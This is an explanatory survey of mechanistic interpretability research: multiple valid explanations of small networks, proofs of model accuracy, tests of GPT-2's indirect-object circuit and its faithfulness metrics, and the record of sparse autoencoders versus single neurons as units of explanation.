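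Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the neurons have the properties both accounts describe, but that neither explains how the neurons together produce the right answer. In their own explanation, the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, and each neuron's weights come from a pair of these vectors. This also solved the old puzzle of why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix far more often than another. The common type shuffles 5 vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons for its pairs, while the rare type shuffles 10 and needs at least 100.

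*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since explained part of this theoretically. It proves that training drives each neuron in a two-layer network towards a single irreducible representation, the basic type of matrix from which all the others are built. For groups in which order does not matter, such as modular addition, it also describes how the neurons' outputs combine to produce an answer by something like a majority vote.

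Stander and colleagues had tested their account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a model for which that account could not be true, and got qualitatively similar results. Interventions can refute an explanation, but here passing them was only weak support for it.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations could pass such tests, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation has to identify which logic gates the network uses and which neurons implement them. Different sets of gates can compute XOR, such as those for "A or B, but not both" and those for "A without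 B, or B without A".

Méloux and colleagues first worked from the network to the algorithm. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total.

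They then started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could act as the intermediate gates. To test a match, they changed a gate's value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons' activations, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from this search and the earlier one were incompatible.

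Larger networks had even more explanations. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with various gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, though not significantly beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

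Part of this abundance comes from the task. XOR has only four input combinations and one output, so reproducing its outputs rules out few candidate circuits, whereas a modular-addition circuit has to pick the right one of 113 answers for thousands of pairs. The circuit test was also lenient, because it accepted circuits that compute XOR by themselves even if the full network doesn't depend on them.

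One reply that Méloux and colleagues consider is to accept many explanations as long as each one predicts or controls what its user cares about. They point out that two formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. Accepting many explanations is reasonable for someone who only wants predictions, but someone who plans to repair a network needs to know which neurons to change, and incompatible explanations can point to different ones.

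Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation, but in these experiments that still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than another. They prefer stricter requirements, such as making an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component, or making it pass several different kinds of test. They acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Large language models might not have this problem, but Méloux and colleagues think anyone who believes this has to show why it would disappear with scale.

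### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test, in which an explanation has to help prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input is a proof, but it requires no understanding and soon requires too much computation. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. The proof uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so the guarantee is true even if the explanation is bad, though it may be weak.

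They tried this on 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees, including these three.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
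|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the internals | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the way attention grows with the size of the number | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' true accuracy was 99.9%, almost 30 percentage points higher than the shortest of these proofs guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to small leftover errors with no recognisable structure. These errors mostly don't build up in the real network, but someone writing a proof without knowing why has to assume that they all add up in the worst direction. In one attempt, this made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often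 no short explanation for why errors don't build up across layers, which would be a serious obstacle for deep networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour such proofs because they test an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. An inaccurate explanation gives a weaker guarantee, and a complicated one makes the proof longer.

Wu and colleagues used the method to compare the accounts of group networks on 100 networks that combine reorderings of five objects. The account based on classes never yielded a guarantee above 0%. Their own explanation gave guarantees near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for roughly the other half, and checking it took about a third as long as brute force. When they examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation, for instance because some of the expected pairs of vectors were missing. The failed proofs thus showed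 that the explanation did not cover every network, which the neurons' general properties had not revealed because all 100 networks had them.

A failed proof does not show that an explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for the account based on classes may have been too pessimistic, and that account does describe something real about the neurons. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is weak evidence either way. They found the reverse for interventions.

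### Estimating rare behaviour from a network's structure

To get around the build-up of errors, Gross and colleagues suggest assuming that errors behave typically rather than as badly as possible. This would give an estimate instead of a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is trying to build such estimators. Winer (2026) gives a personal account of the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. An estimator would use a network's weights and a description of its inputs to calculate how likely the network is to fail catastrophically, even if nobody had ever seen it do so. Sampling does this poorly when failures are rare. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

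Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole network or in its parts. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, an estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. This is a far stricter standard than that of ordinary circuit research, which usually generalises from a set of prompts.

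ARC's guiding conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, holds that for any network architecture there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture. For multilayer perceptrons with random weights, ARC's researchers have an algorithm that estimates the average output with less computation than sampling. But a random network has learned nothing, and catastrophic behaviour in a trained network would depend on what it had learned. ARC therefore plans to detect structure as training adds it and give the estimator that information. It also needs a way to handle realistic inputs, which people know mostly through examples, and a mathematical definition of good and bad outcomes. Even a successful estimator might not produce an explanation that a person could read.

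### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then pruned the parts not needed for a simple task. The remaining circuits were often small enough to check one connection at a time, and many of their neurons corresponded to recognisable concepts.

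Setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team found it hard to keep circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A circuit from a sparse model also explains only that model, and the team's results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones were preliminary.

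## Indirect object identification in GPT-2: how a proposed circuit is tested

Researchers can't run a language model on every possible input, so they have to test a proposed mechanism on samples. They have done this most thoroughly for the way GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit for this task, and later researchers have used that circuit as a standard case for trying out tests of circuits.

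Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The average across 100,000 prompts was 3.56. At that value, the model gives the correct name about 35 times the probability of the other. The correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

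This score excludes every other word the model might write. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, had GPT-2 small produce the next word, and it gave the right name 92% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it comes to write a name at all.

### The proposed circuit

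The proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names that have appeared so far, discard any name that appeared twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attributed these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position |
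| Previous-token | 2 | At "and", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "and", which also gives away where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition (S for "subject") | 4 | At the final "to", collect this information from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
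| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do little normally, but replace the name movers if someone removes them |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change can reach only a chosen destination. They took one head's activation from a prompt with three unrelated names, let it affect only the logits, and identified the heads that mattered as the name movers. They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries, and so on back towards the input. The team also tested separately what the heads do. For example, when they passed a name through a name mover's weights, the same name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

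Surprisingly, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over, an instance of self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

The circuit contains only attention heads, but the MLPs keep running in every test of it. When all the MLPs after the first layer were removed, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The proposed circuit therefore explains how heads move information about names between positions, but not what the MLPs contribute.

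### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over prompts that use the same template but three different names, so that no name repeats. The average preserves the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which one. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, F(C) is the circuit's, and C \ K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

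Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, which is 0.46 below the model's 3.56. The often-quoted result that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance is the ratio of these two values, 3.10 / 3.56.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still omit much of the mechanism. The team also tested a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads, which had a gap of only 0.1 and so recovered about 97% of the full model's score. On faithfulness alone, this circuit looks better than the larger one, even though it includes fewer of the relevant parts.

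Completeness asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.

Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and a researcher finds only one. The circuit is faithful, since one copy is enough to do the task. But if the researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is left empty while the model can still do the task with the other copy, so their performance differs greatly.

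The circuit did less well on this test. There are too many sets K to try them all. Random sets and whole types of heads produced small gaps, but a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several types, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

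Minimality asks whether every head v in the circuit is needed:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for at least one set K.

The test removes the set K first because a head with a backup appears useless until the backup is removed. For instance, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing the fourth lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but the standard was low, since some backup heads passed while changing the logit difference by only about 1% of the model's total.

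### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The three formulas measure how much the heads matter. They don't test whether the heads do what the algorithm says. For that, researchers use causal abstraction, which Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe as aligning a network's low-level computations with a high-level model that people can interpret. The basic test is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher makes the same change to the algorithm and to the network and compares the results. For the indirect-object task it could go like this:

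1. Write the algorithm with an explicit variable. Here the variable records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the algorithm outputs the name in the other place.
2. Choose the activations that should hold this variable, in this case the outputs of the S-inhibition heads at the final "to".
3. Take a base prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the value is "first". Take a source prompt that begins "When Mary and John" and is otherwise the same, where the value is "second".
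4. Run the algorithm on the base prompt but set the variable to "second". It now outputs the name in first place, "John".
5. Run the network on the base prompt, but copy in the S-inhibition outputs from the source prompt. If the algorithm describes the network, the network should switch to "John" too.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of many prompt pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Wang and colleagues did not use this framework, but they ran the same kind of patching experiment and measured the average logit difference. They varied both the repeated name and its position in the source prompt.

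| Repeated name in the source prompt | Same position as in the base prompt | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name ("John") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name ("Mary") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position turned 3.55 into −0.99, so the model switched to "John" on average, as the algorithm predicts. But an algorithm that uses position alone also predicts the same result in every row, and the results differed because the heads pass on the name as well. Wang and colleagues found that the values in the table are roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the same, random or other name. On this evidence, the network discards "John" mostly by using its position in the sentence, a detail the three-step algorithm leaves out.

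Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. It makes all the changes that should leave the output unaltered if the hypothesis is right, whereas an interchange intervention usually makes a change that should alter it. The researcher first states which properties of the prompt matter to each part of the network. Suppose that the S-inhibition heads depend only on the repeated name and its position. Their outputs on the example should then be interchangeable with those from "When John and Anna went to the park, John gave a book to". The researcher swaps them in, and replaces the activations of parts that supposedly don't matter with those from random prompts. The researcher then makes new swaps in the parts that feed into the S-inhibition heads, and continues back to the input. If the average logit difference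 stays about the same, the hypothesis has left out nothing that matters to it. A drop means that some part was carrying information that the hypothesis omits.

A vague hypothesis can pass easily. If the hypothesis is that every part depends on the entire prompt, the only permitted swap is with the same prompt, so nothing changes. The full procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it treats each route through the network separately. A route through GPT-2 small can pass through any one of 12 heads, or none, in each of 12 layers, which makes about 23 trillion routes even without the MLPs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) left such tests out of their experiments in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describing them as often intractable in practice.

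### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues recalculated the 87% figure, changing one choice at a time in how the test removes the rest of the model.

| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove heads outside the circuit | Remove connections outside the circuit | Much higher |
| Replace activations with an average over three-name prompts | Replace them with activations from one such prompt | Lower, though not significantly so when removing connections |
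| Distinguish between token positions | Treat all positions alike | Lower |
| Average the logit differences, then take the ratio | Take the ratio for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations, and was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

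The choice in the last row of the table can greatly change the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. The ratios for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, so the circuit matches the model on neither. In the real results, scores from the original method also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit reproduces the model's average logit difference much better than its behaviour on individual prompts.

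Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections but tested it by removing heads. Removing connections instead, which fits their hypothesis better, gave a typical score well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, so it is probably missing something that normally weakens the preference.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what question is being tested. They don't conclude that the circuit is wrong, or that one kind of ablation is right. Replacing activations with averages tests how the model picks a name, given that a name is due. Replacing them with zeros also removes the information that a name is due, so the circuit would have to include the parts that supply it. They illustrated this with tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. In one, one connection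 carried only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. That connection belongs to the circuit if the test uses zeros, but not if it uses activations from other inputs. Three automatic methods had seemed unable to recover the true circuits of two such models, but all three recovered them perfectly once the definition of the true circuit used the same ablation as the methods.

Two circuits for one behaviour can therefore both be right if they are answers to different questions. But this doesn't explain the variation between prompts, which appeared even when the method stayed the same.

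### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names repeat. They tested this by putting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence instead repeated "John", which the prompt already repeats, the model scored the wrong name higher only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

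The three-step algorithm correctly predicted the weakness but not its size. When both names are repeated, the algorithm discards both and has no answer, yet the model still ranked the right name higher about three times in four. The model must be using some other information, and Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens on these prompts. They also concede that, with enough effort, someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit. The experiment is good evidence that the circuit is partly right, but it does little to show that the circuit predicts anything black-box testing would miss.

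### Comparing the circuit with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
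- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the experimenters had added for comparison.

The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests. The tests are strict, but two circuits in compiled transformers passed all of them, and an induction circuit in a toy transformer passed the ones for independence and minimality.

The circuit can fail on minimality even though the earlier result found that every head is needed, because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested whether each head matters once some suitable set of other heads has been removed. Shi and colleagues tested whether each connection matters while the rest of the circuit is intact, and found they could delete about 20% of the connections with little effect on faithfulness. A backup can pass the first test and fail the second.

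In an easier test, Shi and colleagues found that the proposed circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This would be very unlikely if Wang and colleagues had chosen the attention heads at random. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits researchers have found in trained transformers don't strictly meet the ideal but are far from random.

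When the experimenters replaced activations with those from altered prompts, removing the circuit reduced performance more than removing the whole model did. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. A large drop in performance after an ablation is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is good.

### Finding the same circuit again

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand over many experiments. Researchers now mostly use automatic methods, which score every connection by its estimated effect on the output and keep the highest-scoring ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits vary under minor changes. They tested three tasks, including this one, on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2.

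Part of the instability comes from the model. Even when the team computed a connection's effect on GPT-2 small exactly, that effect varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded the mean.

The team then drew 100 random resamples of each set of prompts and searched for a circuit using each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.56 across all models and tasks, so two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap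 under resampling is at least 0.8.

Changing the method could matter far more. On the indirect-object task in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, two closely related methods produced circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one, an overlap of 0.07. Both circuits were also poor, since each gave a different answer from the full model on about 69% of prompts or more. The low overlap may therefore reflect failed searches more than a conflict between two good explanations. The newer model is probably not the only cause, since Mahale's circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small barely overlapped either.

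Méloux and colleagues are cautious about the cause of the instability. Several different circuits might explain the behaviour equally well, as in the tiny networks that compute XOR, but too few prompts or noisy estimates would also produce different circuits. Their measure also counts every connection equally, so the circuits could share a stable core while their other connections vary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes discovery methods with provable guarantees as a remedy, on the grounds that most existing methods are heuristic and that even small changes to an input can make a circuit unfaithful.

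### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

If every team tests circuits in its own way, nobody can tell whether methods for finding them are improving. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to fix the tasks, prompts and scoring. Besides indirect objects it covers arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It defines faithfulness as

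f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the ablated network scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1.

Because f depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows, the benchmark evaluates each method at sizes from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them. If C_k is the circuit that uses a share k of the connections, the two overall scores are

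CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while CMD (circuit–model distance) measures how far circuits depart from the full model in either direction. If f is 1.5 for every circuit up to half the network and 1 after that, CPR is 1.25, which is better than a perfect copy of the model would get. CMD is 0.25, because the excess counts as error. CMD is the relevant score for explaining what the model does.

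*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the best methods reached a CMD of 0.02, where 0 is perfect and random circuits got 0.75. But one of these methods scored 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, the best score was 0.18.

A near-perfect CMD doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. To check this, the benchmark includes a model trained to do the indirect-object task with a known circuit, and scores methods on how well they rank its true connections above false ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The best score Arad and colleagues list for this model is 0.81, and a method with a CMD of only 0.03 on GPT-2 small got 0.71. These are different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reproducing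 a model's outputs is easier than recovering its mechanism.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) observes that circuit discovery has mostly been limited to a few standard tasks, because ordinary datasets are hard to turn into the matched pairs of prompts that patching needs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as MIB test where a circuit is, and proposes a benchmark for explanations of what its components do.

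### How flexible a mapping may be

A separate track of MIB does test a kind of explanation. Entrants must find where a network stores a variable of an algorithm, such as the position of the repeated name, using a mapping that translates activations into values of the variable and back. Their answers are then checked with interchange interventions.

The definition of causal abstraction sets no limit on how complicated this mapping may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted mappings make almost any network count as an implementation of almost any algorithm. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect-object task, and reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

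This is possible because even a random network has different activations for different prompts. A flexible enough mapping can identify the prompt from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and produce activations that lead to the required output. The network then passes the test even though the mapping did the computation.

The usual reply is that mappings must be restricted, most often to linear ones. Distributed alignment search, which did best on this track when Mueller and colleagues introduced the track, looks for a variable along a few directions in the activations. Such a simple mapping is much less able to do the task itself. But the restriction relies on the assumption that networks store variables as directions, and it will miss any variable stored another way. Arad and colleagues report significant gains from non-linear mappings in the later competition. Those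 gains could mean that some variables aren't stored as directions, or only that the mappings had more freedom.

MIB guards against some of this by testing on names that do not appear in the training prompts, so a mapping that has only memorised names should fail, though one that has learned to detect repetition might still pass. Training the same kind of mapping on a random network would be a useful check, because a high score there could not come from anything the network had learned. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a gain in accuracy. Until there is one, an interchange-intervention accuracy means little unless the mapping that produced it is also described.

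## Sparse autoencoder features and single neurons: the search for units of explanation

The indirect-object circuit consists of attention heads and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The MLPs hold about two-thirds of each layer's parameters in a standard transformer, so explaining a large model also requires finding parts inside them that people can name. Researchers first tried single neurons, then sparse autoencoder features, and some have recently returned to neurons.

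A unit's name may describe what makes it fire (take a large value) or what it does to the output when it fires, and the two can differ. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's prediction in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John. Even knowing both what triggers the neuron and what it adds would give us only one of the many terms that make up the model's answer.

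### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 study by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, made standard examples of this neuron and of a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons.

Single neurons in language models also looked hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A human rater scored a sample of neurons on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

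OpenAI tried to automate the work in the same year. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a description of the neuron. It then used only that description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score measured how well the guesses matched the real activations. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. A low score could mean that the neuron had no simple meaning or that it had one GPT-4 failed to find, and most researchers settled on the first explanation.

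Shone and Dunlap list further reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. Explanations changed when researchers used a different set of texts, representations seemed to change between layers, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Superposition seemed to explain much of this, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to recover the overlapping features.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

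A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from the model, converts it into a long list of unit activations f, and tries to rebuild x from that list. In the basic version,

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b and c are adjustable offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W₂ is one unit's direction in the model's activation space. Researchers collect activations while the model reads a large amount of text, and adjust W₁, W₂, b and c to minimise

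L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises the total activity of the units, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions very long and the activations tiny.

A small example shows why the penalty leads to sparse codes. Take an activation x = (1.6, 1.2) and three units with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder can rebuild x perfectly with the first two units at 1.6 and 1.2, for a total activity of 2.8, or with the third unit alone at 2. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.28 and 0.20, so training favours the single unit. Lowering that unit to 1.95 reduces the loss slightly further, to 0.1975, the sum of a squared error of 0.0025 and a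 penalty of 0.195. The penalty therefore also makes activations too small. Newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

Sparsity can also distort the units. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described an effect called feature absorption. A unit that seems to fire on words beginning with S may stay silent on "short", because another unit for "short" already includes the information about the first letter, and activating both would increase the sparsity penalty. The name "begins with S" would then be correct on nearly every example an analyst looked at, but wrong for words such as "short".

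The autoencoder's training loss L does not measure whether its units match human concepts or what the model does with the activation x. Researchers hope that sparse units will be meaningful and that the model will use them, but they have to test both after training.

### Dictionaries for large models

Anthropic's researchers extracted a dictionary of 4,096 units from the one-layer model's 512 neurons. The median unit scored 12 on the rubric, compared with 0 for the median neuron. One unit fired on Arabic script and made Arabic tokens more likely, although no single neuron corresponded to it.

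In May 2024 Anthropic reported dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercially available model. The largest had 34 million units, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Some units were quite abstract. One responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers set this unit to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. The experiment is weaker evidence of what the unit does at normal values.

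Coverage was poor even with so many units. About 65% of the units never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found units for only about 60% of the boroughs. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% uncaptured.

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct matters more than such percentages suggest. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million units on GPT-4 in 2024 and found that, when run on the reconstructed activations, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a dictionary at just one layer usually does damage equivalent to cutting training compute by more than a factor of ten, or even a hundred. He complained that papers report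 the rise in loss on a linear scale, which hides this damage. Going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes more computation than the last. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study, basically agreed, but wanted dictionaries judged also by whether people can explain when each unit fires. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well, and guessed that the dictionaries could be useful anyway.

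### The tests of 2025

Experiments in 2025 tested whether sparse autoencoder features were useful. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in chatbot users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were missing from its training data. A detector that used the single best feature could not fit the training examples. One that combined about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

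DeepMind's team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, and it too generalised worse, so the dictionary had lost some of the information that mattered for this task. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, though it did not call sparse autoencoders useless.

Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes built from dictionary units with standard probes on 113 datasets. They included conditions in which a dictionary should help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. Dictionary probes did better on some datasets. But adding them to a set of standard probes, and choosing the best probe for each dataset without looking at the test results, did not consistently improve performance. They also tried the dictionaries on tasks such as finding mislabelled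 data, and each time a simpler method did about as well.

AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers published in January 2025, tests detection and steering on two Gemma models, using concepts taken from the published descriptions of dictionary units. Dictionary units averaged about 0.70 on detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another method, which uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored 0.94. Steering is scored out of 2 for expressing the concept while still answering the request fluently. Dictionary units scored 0.17 and the difference of averages scored 0.24. Asking for the concept in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals, scored 0.89.

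Poor descriptions caused much of the failure at detection. When the Stanford researchers used labelled examples to pick the unit that detected each concept best, detection rose to about 0.92, but steering did not improve. So the dictionaries contained good detectors with the wrong descriptions, and a unit that detected a concept well was not necessarily good for steering the output.

Dictionaries are also hard to reproduce. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. With 131,072 units, the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. They concluded that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. An analyst who explains a behaviour with a unit from one dictionary may find no such unit in another.

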